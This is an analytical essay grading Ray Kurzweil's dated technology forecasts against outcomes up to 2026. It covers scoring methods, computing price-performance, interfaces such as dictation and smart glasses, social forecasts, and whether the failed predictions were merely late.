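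Someone jokingly suggested measuring a prediction's difficulty by its complexity in bits. The reply was that "it will rain in Oxford at some point this year" is very complex by that measure but still not impressive. Difficulty depends on how unlikely the prediction seemed at the time, which is hard to judge afterwards. Even people who had graded the predictions worried that some looked obvious only in hindsight.

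A forecaster with enough obvious predictions can raise his score as high as he likes. He can also count one insight many times by splitting it into related predictions. One reader imagined making a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, nearly all of which would succeed or fail together. Luu's list has a milder version of this problem. Four of its items are about self-driving cars: the "cybernetic chauffeurs" of the early 2000s, the intelligent roads of 2009, and two items for 2019. If self-driving cars had worked early and everywhere, that one technology could have doubled Kurzweil's successes from 4 to 8 out of 59.

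Some of Kurzweil's defenders think he deserves credit for boldness. Someone whose many bold predictions all come true ten years late has understood something important, even if every bet lost money. Luu accepts this in principle but says it doesn't fit the predictions he graded, because the ones that came true were dull, such as that the world economy wouldn't collapse and that cochlear implants would be widely used by 2019. The number of implants had continued to grow slowly, so the success of that prediction owes nothing to the law of accelerating returns.

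Luu compares two imaginary forecasters. One makes 40 boring predictions and gets 7 right. The other makes the same 40, plus 22 wild ones that all turn out wrong. The second forecaster has a lower percentage right, and Luu sees no reason to excuse this because the extra predictions were wild. That seems right, since a failed wild prediction shows only that the forecaster was willing to make it. Any bonus for difficulty should go to wild predictions that succeed.

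Cautious predictions can score very well without being much use. Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. Luu admires the record but points out that Caplan mostly waits for someone to make an unrealistic claim and then bets against it. A forecaster who works this way will never predict a big change until it's already very likely. Kurzweil was trying to describe the world twenty years ahead, so a perfect score would probably have meant that his predictions were too cautious.

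### How other forecasters scored

Luu's grading of other futurists is the closest thing to a fair comparison, because he applied roughly the same standards to all of them. He took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so he wasn't choosing people for their successes or failures. Most had made predictions that were too vague or too far ahead to score. The physicist Michio Kaku, who had called Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous", got 3 per cent for the first part of *Visions* (1997). Patrick Dixon, who wrote the business book *Futurewise* (1998), got 10 per cent, the best result for any futurist Luu could score.

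Kurzweil's 7 per cent is therefore ordinary for a futurist under Luu's rules. The order of the three scores doesn't mean much. Luu says that Kaku's score would double to 6 per cent if one half-right prediction got full credit, which implies that Luu graded only about 17 of Kaku's predictions and that none of the others succeeded.

The software engineer Steve Yegge did much better, with 4.5 out of 9. Luu thinks Yegge would have got 7 or 8 under the more generous rules that people often apply to futurists. But Yegge was writing in 2004 about his own industry, mostly about the next five to ten years, and Luu picked him from memory as someone who had been right before. The comparison supports Luu's view that deep knowledge of a field helps, but it doesn't show how Yegge would have scored on predictions about medicine, warfare and education in 2019.

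Karnofsky wanted evidence about people who hadn't become famous for being right, so he commissioned Arb Research to grade predictions by Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb ignored their fiction and searched about a third of their non-fiction. Its graders rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something prescient with no trend behind it. "Difficult" in the table means a 4 or a 5. Karnofsky's percentages leave out predictions Arb classed as ambiguous or near misses, and the next column counts those as failures.

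| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's score | Counting near misses as wrong | Karnofsky's score, difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

The last column comes closest to measuring boldness. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on their difficult predictions than on the rest, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Karnofsky found many of Heinlein's other successes obvious, such as the prediction that nobody would have invented time travel. Asimov's successes included a 1964 forecast that by 2014 people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. The difficulty ratings are still matters of opinion. For example, Karnofsky disagreed when Arb lowered its rating of one of Clarke's predictions about communications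 satellites.

Luu thinks these scores are too high. Some of the predictions Arb marked as right say only that something "may well" happen, and one is a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Luu would have refused to grade them. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, which makes it hard to mark them wrong for being late, so Arb gave them the average date of the same author's dated predictions. Asimov's 44 per cent is hard to compare with Kurzweil's 42 per cent because Kurzweil had to be right by a particular year, while most of Asimov's deadlines were Arb's estimates.

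People who grade themselves get higher scores. The futurist Andy Hines reviewed forecasts for 2025 that he and his colleagues had made in the 1990s, and judged 66 per cent correct and another 22 per cent essentially correct. He seems to have done this well before 2025, so he must often have been judging whether forecasts were on course to come true. He also reports that Ed Cornish, a former president of the World Future Society, found 67 per cent of his own forecasts accurate. Hines considered Kurzweil's 86 per cent "essentially sound". Luu mentions another futurist who gave himself 5 out of 10, but most commenters on Hacker News gave him at most 1. Yegge is an exception, since he thought people had been too generous to him.

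### How to write a forecast that someone can score

The road passage needed only a few more details. Kurzweil could have predicted that by the end of 2009 at least 1,000 miles of public highway in the United States would steer ordinary cars, according to federal road statistics. That wording would define "in use" and give scorers a data source and a deadline. He could also have marked the sentence about local roads as a comment and published a numbered list of his predictions, so that nobody had to decide whether he had made 108, 147 or 172.

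He could also have given probabilities. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* criticizes futurists for being too certain but doesn't grade predictions that say "may". For scoring, "may" is worse than either a flat claim or a probability. Graders can count how many flat claims come true, and if a forecaster says 70 per cent, they can check whether about 70 per cent of such claims come true.

The usual way to score a single probability is the Brier score. For one prediction it is

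(p − x)²

where p is the probability given, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. Spicer considers Brier scores inappropriate for texts like Asimov's, and they would be no easier to apply to Kurzweil's, because the probabilities aren't there.

Suppose, though, that Kurzweil had given the intelligent highways a 70 per cent chance and the conventional local roads 99 per cent, while a group of ordinary readers in 1999 had said 20 and 99. (These figures are invented.) The highways didn't appear, so he gets 0.49 for them and the readers get 0.04. For the local roads, both get 0.0001. The easy prediction no longer helps him, because the readers found it just as easy. If the highways had appeared, he would have got 0.09 and the readers 0.64, giving him full credit for his boldness. The readers' score also replaces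 the missing chance rate as the benchmark.

Stated probabilities would make it easier to judge whether forecasters of this kind are overconfident, which is the most serious charge against them. Karnofsky describes a 2002 study that judged about 45 per cent of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's well-known book *The Year 2000* to be accurate. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser took Kahn and Wiener to be 90 to 95 per cent confident, and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky thinks 45 per cent is respectable for such predictions, and that the mistake was to present them as near certainties. Without stated probabilities, Kahn and Wiener's confidence is a matter of interpretation, as Kurzweil's is. Luu warns that a probability is no use if the forecaster adds it at the end without understanding the subject.

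Few people wrote popular books this way in the 1990s, so it may be unfair to expect it of Kurzweil. But he did something similar in 2002, when he and Kapor bet $20,000 over the Turing test and negotiated elaborate rules for deciding the winner.

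## Did the hardware forecasts do better than the interface and social ones?

Kurzweil's own grades don't support the claim, often made by his defenders, that he was right about computers and wrong only about what people would do with them. In his 2010 essay, he puts 26 predictions under the heading of the computer itself and marks 19 of them, or 73 per cent, entirely correct, compared with 79 per cent of the other 121. But that heading also covers dictation, e-books and where people keep their films, so it is a poor guide to hardware. The forecasts that give a speed or a capacity are a better test, because a grader can check them without deciding what "common" means.

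### The numerical forecasts

The table includes the forecasts from the dated chapters and two from the 1999 book's chapter on hardware, one for memory and one for ordinary personal computers. Kurzweil's prices are in 1999 dollars, so $1,000 is equivalent to about $1,290 in 2009, $1,530 in 2019 and $1,930 in 2025. Chip speeds are theoretical peaks, which real programs seldom reach.

| Forecast (speeds in calculations per second) | Due | Outcome | How far too high |
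|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 buys 10^12 | 2009 | 2.7 × 10^12 on a graphics card, 8.5 × 10^10 on an ordinary processor | Met on graphics cards, 12 times on ordinary processors |
| A supercomputer reaches 2 × 10^16 | 2009 | 1.8 × 10^15 | 11 times |
| $4,000 buys 2 × 10^16 | 2019 | 5.4 × 10^13 in 32-bit arithmetic, 4.4 × 10^14 in 16-bit | 370 or 45 times |
| $1,000 buys 10^15 bits of memory | 2023 | About 7 × 10^12 bits | 140 times |
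| $1,000 buys an ordinary PC with 2 × 10^16 | 2025 | About 5 × 10^12 | 4,000 times |
| $1,000 buys 2 × 10^19 | 2029 | By 2025, 4.2 × 10^14 in 16-bit, 1.7 × 10^15 in 4-bit | So far 48,000 or 12,000 times |

The 2009 price forecast was very good. Kurzweil cites Nvidia's GTX 280, a graphics card that peaked at 0.9 trillion calculations per second and cost about $500, with another $500 for the rest of the computer. AMD's Radeon HD 5870, which came out in September 2009 for about $380, peaked at 2.7 trillion.

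An endnote in the 1999 book makes the forecast look better still. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 100 billion calculations per second on an ordinary processor in 2009, and 4 trillion on chips designed for neural networks. He reached his forecast of a trillion by assuming that at least a quarter of the work would be neural-network computing. A quad-core desktop processor of 2009 peaked at about 85 billion, and the best graphics cards came within a factor of two of 4 trillion. Both numbers were close, although he was wrong about the kind of chip, since most people bought graphics cards to play games.

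The supercomputer forecast was too high mainly because of one multiplier. The book's main text puts supercomputers at 1,000 to 10,000 times the speed of a personal computer, which would have meant 1 to 10 petaflops in 2009. The endnote behind the dated prediction uses 20,000 times, which gives 20 petaflops. Jaguar, the world's fastest machine in November 2009, ran at about 1.8 petaflops on the standard test. IBM's Sequoia reached 16 petaflops on the same test in 2012, with a theoretical peak of 20.

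Kurzweil also predicted that people would combine idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a brain, and he marked this correct. His main example, the protein-folding project Folding@home, ran at 3.9 petaflops, about a fifth of the capacity he had specified. Oddly, he rated the supercomputer forecast, which needed the same 20 petaflops, only "essentially correct".

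### What counts as a calculation?

By 2019 Kurzweil's price forecast was badly wrong, though the size of the error depends on the precision of the arithmetic. His $4,000 was worth about $6,100 by then, enough to buy a computer with four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. Each card peaked at about 13 trillion calculations per second in 32-bit arithmetic, which represents numbers to about seven decimal places. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses this format to compare chips consistently, and notes that newer chips are often faster in less precise formats. The RTX 2080 Ti could do about 110 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, using circuits that Nvidia had added for neural networks.

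Kurzweil never specified a number format, but he allowed a million billion bits of memory for the brain's 100 trillion connections, or ten bits each. The 16-bit figure therefore seems the fairest for 2019, and by that measure his forecast was about 45 times too high. A very generous grader could use 4-bit numbers, which have only sixteen possible values, and reduce the error to about elevenfold. A strict grader could double every gap, because chip makers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, and a simulated connection needs both.

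The success of the 2009 hardware forecast also depends on the number format. Scientists often need 64-bit arithmetic, and at that precision the GTX 280 performed less than a tenth of a trillion calculations per second.

In Kurzweil's defence, he correctly predicted an enormous change. His table of machines ends in 1998 with 133 million calculations per second per $1,000, and his 2019 forecast implied an improvement of nearly 40 million times. The actual improvement, in 16-bit arithmetic, was about 800,000 times. A forecast of a thousandfold improvement would have been much less accurate.

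Most of the shortfall came after 2009. The forecasts required price-performance to rise 5,000-fold over the next decade, but in 32-bit arithmetic it rose perhaps five- to fifteenfold, depending on which card is used as the baseline. Kurzweil also expected the amount of memory a dollar buys to double every eighteen months, but between 1998 and 2023 it doubled about every two and a half years.

The research group Epoch AI tracks the price-performance of AI chips in bit-operations, which weight each calculation by the number of bits it handles, so that a switch to less precise numbers doesn't look like progress. By that measure, performance per dollar grew by about 49 per cent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Epoch AI (2026) gave the same rate in November. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 21 months, about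 twice as long as Kurzweil's forecasts allow.

The forecast for 2029 is therefore almost certain to fail. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer card that launched in January 2025 at $1,999, peaks at about 1.7 × 10^15 calculations per second in 4-bit arithmetic. By Kurzweil's estimate that is a twelfth of a human brain, and he predicted 1,000 brains. Data-centre chips offer less for the same money, about a thirtieth of a brain in 4-bit arithmetic, based on Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar for the end of 2025. Four more years of growth at 49 per cent a year would multiply price-performance by five, and even 66 per cent a year would multiply it by less than eight. Even starting from the RTX 5090 and assuming the faster rate, the forecast would still be more than a thousand times too high.

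Total computing power has grown much faster than this because companies have bought far more chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about 75,000 brains by Kurzweil's estimate. But he predicted that by 2029 more than 99 per cent of all computing capacity, counting human brains, would be nonhuman. Reaching that share would take about eleven million data centres of that size.

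Most of the failures in the table come from the same mistake about the rate of growth, repeated in forecasts for later and later dates, so these forecasts aren't independent tests.

### Nanotubes and spinning disks

Kurzweil did worse at predicting what computers would be made of. He predicted that lattices of carbon nanotubes would be a prevalent form of circuitry by 2019. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote in 2020 that nanotube chips were "not even on the horizon". MIT researchers had reported a working processor with about 14,000 nanotube transistors in 2019, but commercial chips had billions of silicon ones.

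His broader idea that chips would be built upwards did better. By 2019 manufacturers were selling flash memory with more than ninety layers of cells, which is close to what he meant by three-dimensional circuits.

Flash memory was also supposed to replace the spinning disk. The 2009 chapter says that rotating memories are on their way out but survive in servers, which described the next decade well. Kurzweil points to a Toshiba laptop with a 512-gigabyte flash drive and notes that such drives start faster, make no noise and have no moving parts to break, but cost more. Electronic memory should have replaced disks entirely by 2019, but manufacturers still shipped roughly 300 million disks that year because they were cheaper for data centres storing huge amounts of rarely used data.

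Two smaller hardware forecasts failed in a similar way. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 tiny devices using ultrasound to place sounds anywhere in a room would be replacing loudspeakers. He marks this partially correct, although he admits that no consumer product used the technology. He also predicted that by 2019 pinhead-sized devices would have replaced most camera lenses. Instead, new phones often had two or three cameras, each with its own lens.

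### Glasses, touch and speech

The interface forecasts have a mixed record. As predicted, people switched to portable computers and did much more of their reading on screens. Laptops outsold desktops worldwide for the first time in the third quarter of 2008, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million. The successful forecasts mostly involved familiar devices becoming lighter, cheaper or wireless.

Displays in glasses required people to wear something new. When Kurzweil wrote the book, a Seattle company called Microvision was already selling a display that projected images onto the retina, mainly to the military for pilots. An endnote reports that Microvision's chief executive expected a single-chip consumer version before 2000. Ten years later, Kurzweil could cite video glasses from Vuzix that simulated a 67-inch screen seen from ten feet away. Such products made the 2009 prediction defensible, but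 for 2019 he predicted that people would routinely wear displays in glasses or contact lenses, and almost nobody did. Google had sold its Glass headset to the American public for $1,500, but many bystanders disliked the camera, and Google ended consumer sales in 2015.

Virtual touch failed more completely, and the 2020 assessors were unanimous about it. In the 1999 book, Kurzweil describes a user wearing goggles, earphones and a suit that senses movement and stimulates the skin. A frame outside the suit would stop the user's arms from passing through virtual objects, and a treadmill that turned in any direction would let the user walk. The equipment would sit in a booth to protect lamps and other people in the room. Kurzweil thought the visual side needed only "yet faster computers, which we know are always on the way", and expected comfortable headsets at the price of a computer game by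 2007. Faster computers can reduce the delay when someone turns their head, but they don't make a suit comfortable or a booth small enough for a flat.

Dictation is a different case because the technology eventually worked. By 2019 phones could transcribe ordinary speech quite well, but keyboards were still common. Kurzweil dictated parts of the 1999 book himself, using software from the company that had bought his speech-recognition business, so he may have generalized from his own habits. In 2010 he argued that the lack of easy keyboards on pocket computers would create demand for speech recognition, but people learned to type on touchscreens with their thumbs instead. Typing is private and doesn't disturb anyone, and many people find it easier to revise a sentence on a screen than to compose it aloud.

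Paper books survived for similar reasons. Kurzweil said that Amazon's e-books outsold its printed books for the first time in December 2009, and that e-reader screens had at least as much contrast as a paperback. He expected people to use paper books only rarely by 2019, but Americans bought nearly 700 million of them that year.

### Classrooms, meetings and the economy

The two statements that the 2020 assessors rated highest, on privacy and the underclass, were both social forecasts, but some other social forecasts clearly failed. Both successes were predictions that an existing problem would continue, while most of the failures depended on large numbers of people changing their behaviour or on an economy avoiding trouble.

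Remote meetings, which Kurzweil expected to be the norm by 2019, are an unusually good test of why such forecasts fail. When the pandemic closed offices and schools, the video-call company Zoom went from about 10 million meeting participants a day in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020. Computers had hardly improved in those four months, which suggests that Kurzweil had correctly predicted what the technology could do but misjudged what people would choose to do with it.

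Later events support this explanation. Most schools returned to classrooms when they could, even though teachers now had the software and knew how to use it, while many office workers kept working from home part of the week. The same technology suited some activities better than others, and a forecaster could not have predicted which ones from improvements in chip speed.

The economic forecasts have little to do with the price of computing. Kurzweil predicted an unbroken expansion from 1999 to 2009 and attributed it to the growing importance of knowledge in products and services, but that trend didn't prevent a banking crisis. He also predicted that "rapid economic expansion and prosperity" would have continued by 2019. This was partly right. The United States was then in its longest expansion on record, but its economy had grown by only a little over 2 per cent a year since 2009, more slowly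 than in the 1990s, so "rapid" is hard to defend.

### Why prices were easier to forecast in 2009

The common claim that hardware forecasts did better than interface and social ones is true of the price of computing in 2009, but not of hardware in general, and by 2019 it wasn't true of the price either. Price-performance has some advantages as a subject for forecasts, which help explain the early success.

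A price index reflects the work of many companies. If one design fails, a rival's can keep the trend going, and the forecaster doesn't have to know which design will succeed. If four companies are each developing a faster chip, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94 per cent. Kurzweil benefited from this in 2009, when graphics cards did the job he had expected neural-network chips to do. He gave up this advantage when he named nanotubes as the material for 2019.

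A product, by contrast, works only if all its parts do. The touch booth needs at least seven: goggles, earphones, suit, frame, treadmill, booth and software. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being ready on time, again independently, the chance of all seven being ready would be only 21 per cent. The system would then have to be affordable, and people would have to want it.

The index also has a weakness, because errors in the growth rate compound. Human habits change slowly, so a prediction that most people will still type and meet in person can stay correct for decades.

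### Did software do better than hardware?

Unlike Kurzweil's usual defenders, one reader who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought he had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but that his software forecasts were generally much better. The reader thought this was even truer for 2019 than for 2009, and gave the examples of speech recognition, conversational translation apps and live-captioning glasses, which had all become possible only in the previous few years.

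The reader also argued that nobody could have predicted these by extending the trends of 1999. Most translation programs on sale then followed hand-written rules, while researchers were testing methods that counted short sequences of words. Speech recognition was already statistical. Neural networks were unfashionable, and people would have doubted a forecast that they would be widely used. Kurzweil paired them with genetic algorithms, programs that improve by imitating natural selection, and the reader conceded that Kurzweil was wrong about those.

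The view fits the 2019 hardware figures well and is hard to dispute for biology. Kurzweil expected a life span of over one hundred by 2019, but American life expectancy that year was about 79. The view fits 2009 less well. Kurzweil's forecast for the price of computing was among his best for that year, while those for dictation, translating telephones and conversations with animated shop assistants were among his weakest. The reader also gives credit for what software could do, but many of the predictions were about what people would routinely do. Deaf people could buy captioning glasses by 2020, for example, but Kurzweil had said they would routinely read other people's speech on their lenses.

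Later evidence on the pace of software supports the reader. Our World in Data notes that better software and algorithms often bring large speedups on the same hardware. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running language models on standard tests, and found that the cost of a given score had fallen by a factor of about five to ten per year for the most capable models. Hardware price-performance, improving at 49 per cent a year, accounts for only a small part of that fall. Some of the rest may come from companies cutting their profit margins rather than from better software. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that much of the progress in top scores came from using more expensive models.

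Speech recognition and translation also improved roughly as Kurzweil had hoped, though they ran on far weaker machines than he expected. A large error in the hardware forecast therefore doesn't have to mean an equally large error in predicting when a program can do a particular job.

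## Were the failed predictions wrong or only late?

When Armstrong published the 2019 grades, he mentioned a suggestion that most of the 2009 predictions had come true by 2019, and that Kurzweil was therefore right about the events but wrong about the dates. A reader asked whether anyone had established this and was given a link to a futurology forum thread, but the link no longer works. Nobody seems to have regraded the 2009 list as thoroughly as the volunteers first graded it.

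### Two kinds of delay

Kurzweil's dates could be wrong in at least two ways. Everything could happen about ten years after his deadline, or progress could run at half the speed he expected, so that each prediction takes twice as long to come true, counted from 1999.

| Kurzweil's year | With a constant ten-year delay | At half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |

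In 2020 one reader gave a 15 per cent chance that the predictions were late by a constant number of years, and a 25 per cent chance that progress was happening at half the predicted speed. Armstrong expected no consistent pattern, with some predictions right, some premature and some wrong.

Kurzweil's predictions may be late by a constant delay, or progress may run at half the speed he expected. Both hypotheses give the same date for the 2009 list, so only the 2019 list can help us choose between them, and it can't yet. In December 2026 the world should look like the end of Kurzweil's 2016 if the delay is constant, and like the start of his 2013 if progress runs at half speed. Under either hypothesis the 2019 predictions aren't due yet, so those that haven't come true are no evidence against it. A 2009 prediction that still hasn't come true is evidence against both hypotheses, and so is a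 2019 prediction that came true only a year or two late.

A rising score would not by itself be strong evidence of a constant delay. Armstrong noted that most of the predictions stay true once they come true, so scores should rise unless technology stops advancing. Suppose a quarter of a list is true at the deadline, and each remaining prediction has a 5 per cent chance of coming true each year after that, independently of the others. About 55 per cent of the list would be true after ten years and about 73 per cent after twenty, without any constant delay. To support a constant delay, the predictions would have to come true in a cluster around the tenth year.

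(There are exceptions to Armstrong's rule, such as remote teaching, which was the norm only during the pandemic.)

### Ten predictions, marked again

The table covers ten predictions that had failed, or were at best doubtful, by their deadlines. Delays are measured from the end of the year Kurzweil gave. "Partly arrived" means people can buy or use the thing, but it isn't as common or as capable as he predicted.

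| Prediction | Due | In December 2026 | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking machines for paraplegic people have been introduced | 2009 | Arrived in 2014 | 4½ |
| A trillion-dollar company in the north-west of the United States | 2009 | Arrived in 2018 | 9 |
| Deaf people read live transcriptions on portable devices | 2009 | Arrived in 2019 | 9 |
| Telephones translate speech for many language pairs | 2009 | Arrived in 2024 | 14 |
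| Cars drive themselves on highways | 2009 | Partly arrived | 17 so far |
| Most text comes from dictation | 2009 | Partly arrived | 17 so far |
| People are beginning to have relationships with automated personalities | 2019 | Arrived by 2022 | 3 at most |
| Deaf people routinely read captions in their glasses | 2019 | Partly arrived | 7 so far |
| People routinely wear displays in glasses or contact lenses | 2019 | Partly arrived | 7 so far |
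| Convincing touch at a distance is widely available | 2019 | Absent | 7 so far |

Both hypotheses imply a delay of about ten years for all six of the 2009 predictions, and two of the six fit well. The trillion-dollar company is the clearest case because it needs no interpretation. Apple was the first to pass a trillion dollars, in August 2018, but its headquarters are too far south to match the prediction. Amazon, in Seattle, briefly passed the mark a month later, and Microsoft did so in April 2019. The second case is Live Transcribe, a free phone app that turns nearby speech into text for deaf people, which Google released in February 2019.

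The other four don't fit. One arrived much too early, one arrived four years too late, and two are still incomplete. Ten years is a reasonable middle value for the list, but adding ten years to each date would still have been badly wrong for most of these predictions. The ten also aren't a random sample, since most are predictions that people still argue about. A list with more nanotechnology and medicine would probably contain more predictions of things that still don't exist.

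The relationships with automated personalities arrived too early for both hypotheses, at least six years before a constant delay would allow and at least sixteen years before half speed would. On this evidence, Armstrong's view that there is no common pattern looks the best of the three.

### Dictation

Speech recognition now works very well. *语音输入崛起* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, gives the word error rate of one OpenAI transcription model as 2.5 per cent. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that dictation has spread through Silicon Valley offices, where people murmur at their computers all day. *«Sehr geehrte Frau Meier...»* (Weinmann, 2026) describes Swiss office workers dictating their emails.

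The prediction, though, was that most text would come from speech. Jabra's *Beyond the keyboard* reports that 14 per cent of participants preferred talking to typing in a 2025 study of generative AI use by the headset maker and the London School of Economics. The study had 171 participants, according to the full report, so that is about 24 people. MarketingNews' *El 22% de los consumidores ya prefiere hablar antes que escribir* (2026) reports that 22 per cent of consumers in a study by the communications company Twilio preferred speaking to writing. PYMNTS's *Nobody’s Talking* reports that fewer than one in five users found voice the easiest way to use generative AI, and that voice came last in every age group.

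None of these figures measures how much text people dictate. The Twilio figure may also overstate how many people dictate, because the study covered voice notes, which needn't produce any text. But if only about a fifth of people prefer to speak, it's very unlikely that most text comes from speech. When OpenAI improved ChatGPT's dictation in November 2026, Schwartz spent a day speaking to it instead of typing and enjoyed the change more than expected (*I talked to ChatGPT all day instead of typing*, 2026). The experiment probably wouldn't have been worth an article if most people already worked that way.

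Accuracy was clearly not the only obstacle. People speak at 130 to 150 words a minute and type at 40 to 60, according to 虎嗅网, but speech was faster than typing in 1999 too. Cheaper computing doesn't remove the old objections about privacy and noise, or the embarrassment many people feel when talking to a machine in public.

Jabra now expects voice to become the default way of working with AI by 2028, a date it gets by placing its 14 per cent on a standard curve for the adoption of new technologies. Kurzweil used a similar method, and Jabra has a similar interest in the result, since it sells microphones and he had sold speech-recognition software. A preference in one study is also a weak basis for choosing a point on the curve. Royle's *Gen Alpha won’t write emails when they join the workforce in 2030* includes a second opinion from Fabrice Cavarretta of ESSEC Business School, who expects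 people to speak their messages more often but keep reading them as text, because reading is faster than listening and a reader can search for keywords.

If Cavarretta is right, Kurzweil's prediction could still come true about twenty years late. But it could also fail in a way he didn't consider in the 2009 chapter. Someone who says "tell her I can't come on Friday" and lets a language model write the email has dictated seven words, and the model may have written eighty. If that becomes the usual way to write, most text will be neither dictated nor typed.

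### Translation and captions

Translating telephones have arrived in almost the form Kurzweil described. In January 2024 Samsung began selling a phone that translated both sides of an ordinary call in 13 languages, including Japanese, the language in his example. Apple added translation to calls and earphones in 2025. It's harder to say whether such calls are "commonly used", because people who have the feature may not use it, so a stricter grader could say the prediction has only partly come true.

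The 2019 chapter makes a different claim, that high-quality speech translation is routinely available for most common language pairs. That came true about four or five years late, while the same technology was 14 years late for the 2009 deadline. The delays differ mainly because Kurzweil predicted it twice, so anyone calculating his average delay has to decide which deadline to use.

Captions for deaf people also appear in both chapters, first on a portable device and then in glasses. Several small companies sell captioning glasses, and in September 2025 Meta released a $799 pair with a small display in one lens that can caption or translate what another person is saying. These glasses are useful, but most deaf people don't own a pair. Kurzweil also wrote in the 2009 chapter that transcription had "eliminated the primary communication handicap associated with deafness", which would be an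 exaggeration even now, because transcription helps much less in a noisy room where several people talk at once.

### Glasses, touch and walking

Meta's glasses come closest to the everyday displays Kurzweil predicted for 2019, but they still fall far short of them. He described three-dimensional images, sharper than the eye can see, that could overlay the world or block it out. Meta's display covers a small part of one eye's view. Meta's partner EssilorLuxottica sold more than seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025, but most had cameras and speakers and no display. Contact lenses with displays are further behind. Mojo Vision, the best-known company working on them, stopped development in early 2023.

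The technology for simulating touch convincingly has hardly advanced. A few companies sell gloves that press on the fingertips or resist the hand when it closes around a virtual object. They cost thousands of dollars, cover only the hands, and are sold mostly to laboratories and training centres. Nothing on sale resembles the predicted booth, in which users would feel temperature, texture and moisture all over their bodies. If this prediction comes true by 2029, it will be strong evidence for the constant delay, but there's little reason to expect that now.

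Kurzweil made a fairly modest prediction for 2009, that walking machines would have been introduced but not all paraplegic people could use them yet. American regulators cleared the first one for home use, the ReWalk, in 2014, and cleared it for stairs in 2023. For 2019, he predicted that paraplegic people would routinely walk and climb stairs with the help of nerve stimulation, and that their disability would not be noticeable. That is still false. Nearly all paraplegic people still rely on wheelchairs, and ReWalk users need crutches to keep their balance. In 2024 the American government's Medicare programme set its payment for a ReWalk at about $91,000.

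### Companions and teachers

The prediction about automated companions was easy to fulfil, because in the chapter people are only "beginning" to have relationships with them. The companion app Replika opened to the public in 2017, so a generous grader could have marked the prediction correct on time. By late 2022 it was hard to dispute. In a 2025 survey of about a thousand American teenagers by the charity Common Sense Media, 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly.

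The chapter lists teachers among these personalities, and many students now ask chatbots to explain their homework. That part of the forecast came true within three years of 2019. But Kurzweil also predicted that simulated teachers would be responsible for most learning, with human teachers acting mainly as mentors, and schools still don't work that way in 2026.

### Which of Luu's verdicts are out of date?

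Luu graded the predictions in 2022 by their deadlines, so later events can't change his figure of 7 per cent. But he also commented on the state of the technology at the time, and some of those comments are already out of date. He called machine translation of speech "comically bad", good enough to help a tourist get around but not much more. That was harsh in 2022, and it is plainly wrong now.

He was also doubtful about an older prediction that intelligent answering machines would screen calls in the early 2000s by asking about their nature and priority. He wrote that this arguably existed in 2022, but that it would be a stretch to call automated phone menus intelligent. Something closer to the prediction had already arrived in 2018, well over a decade late, when Google began offering it on its own phones. In 2025 Apple added an iPhone feature that asks unknown callers for their name and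 reason for calling.

Luu also wrote that walking exoskeletons weren't meaningfully deployed and that cables hadn't come close to disappearing. Both are still true, although a few more people now have exoskeletons. The comments that went out of date were about speech software, and those that held up were about physical equipment. This fits the view of the reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* who thought Kurzweil's forecasts were better about software than about hardware and biology.

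### What is a late hit worth?

In 2013 another reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* asked how many years late a prediction has to be before it counts as wrong, and how anyone could choose the number objectively. There probably isn't an objective number, because it depends on what the forecast was for. Kurzweil gave a good answer to a deaf teenager in 1999 who wanted to know whether live captions would come within a lifetime, but not to a company deciding when to launch a product, which is the decision he had taken up forecasting to help with. Jibbigo, the translation app he cited in 2010, was well timed according to his forecast, but Facebook bought its maker in 2013 and the app was gone long before phones could translate calls well.

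Kurzweil meant his category "essentially correct" for predictions that came true a year or two late, so it can't include forecasts made ten years ahead that came true 9 or 14 years late. Delays that long are evidence for the direction of his forecasts but against his dates. The dates were what made the forecasts unusual, since many people in 1999 expected machines to translate speech eventually.

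Prototypes help explain how the dates went wrong. The reader who asked about lateness also thought that Google's self-driving car was "probably already finished in 2010", since it had covered thousands of miles by the time the public heard of it. Waymo, which grew out of that project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and started taking ordinary passengers on freeways in November 2025. It gave more than 14 million rides that year, but only in parts of some cities. The prediction for 2019, that driving would be automated on nearly all roads and accidents would be very rare, is still far from true. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, compared with about 42,000 in 1999.

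The cars also work differently from the ones Kurzweil described, which steered by sensors in the highway. Waymo's cars carry their own cameras, radar and laser scanners, and compare what these detect with detailed maps. The roads are as conventional as they were in 1999, so the prediction that "intelligent roads are in use" is false as written. Luu gave futurists credit when a prediction came true by a mechanism they hadn't foreseen, but he considered this generous.

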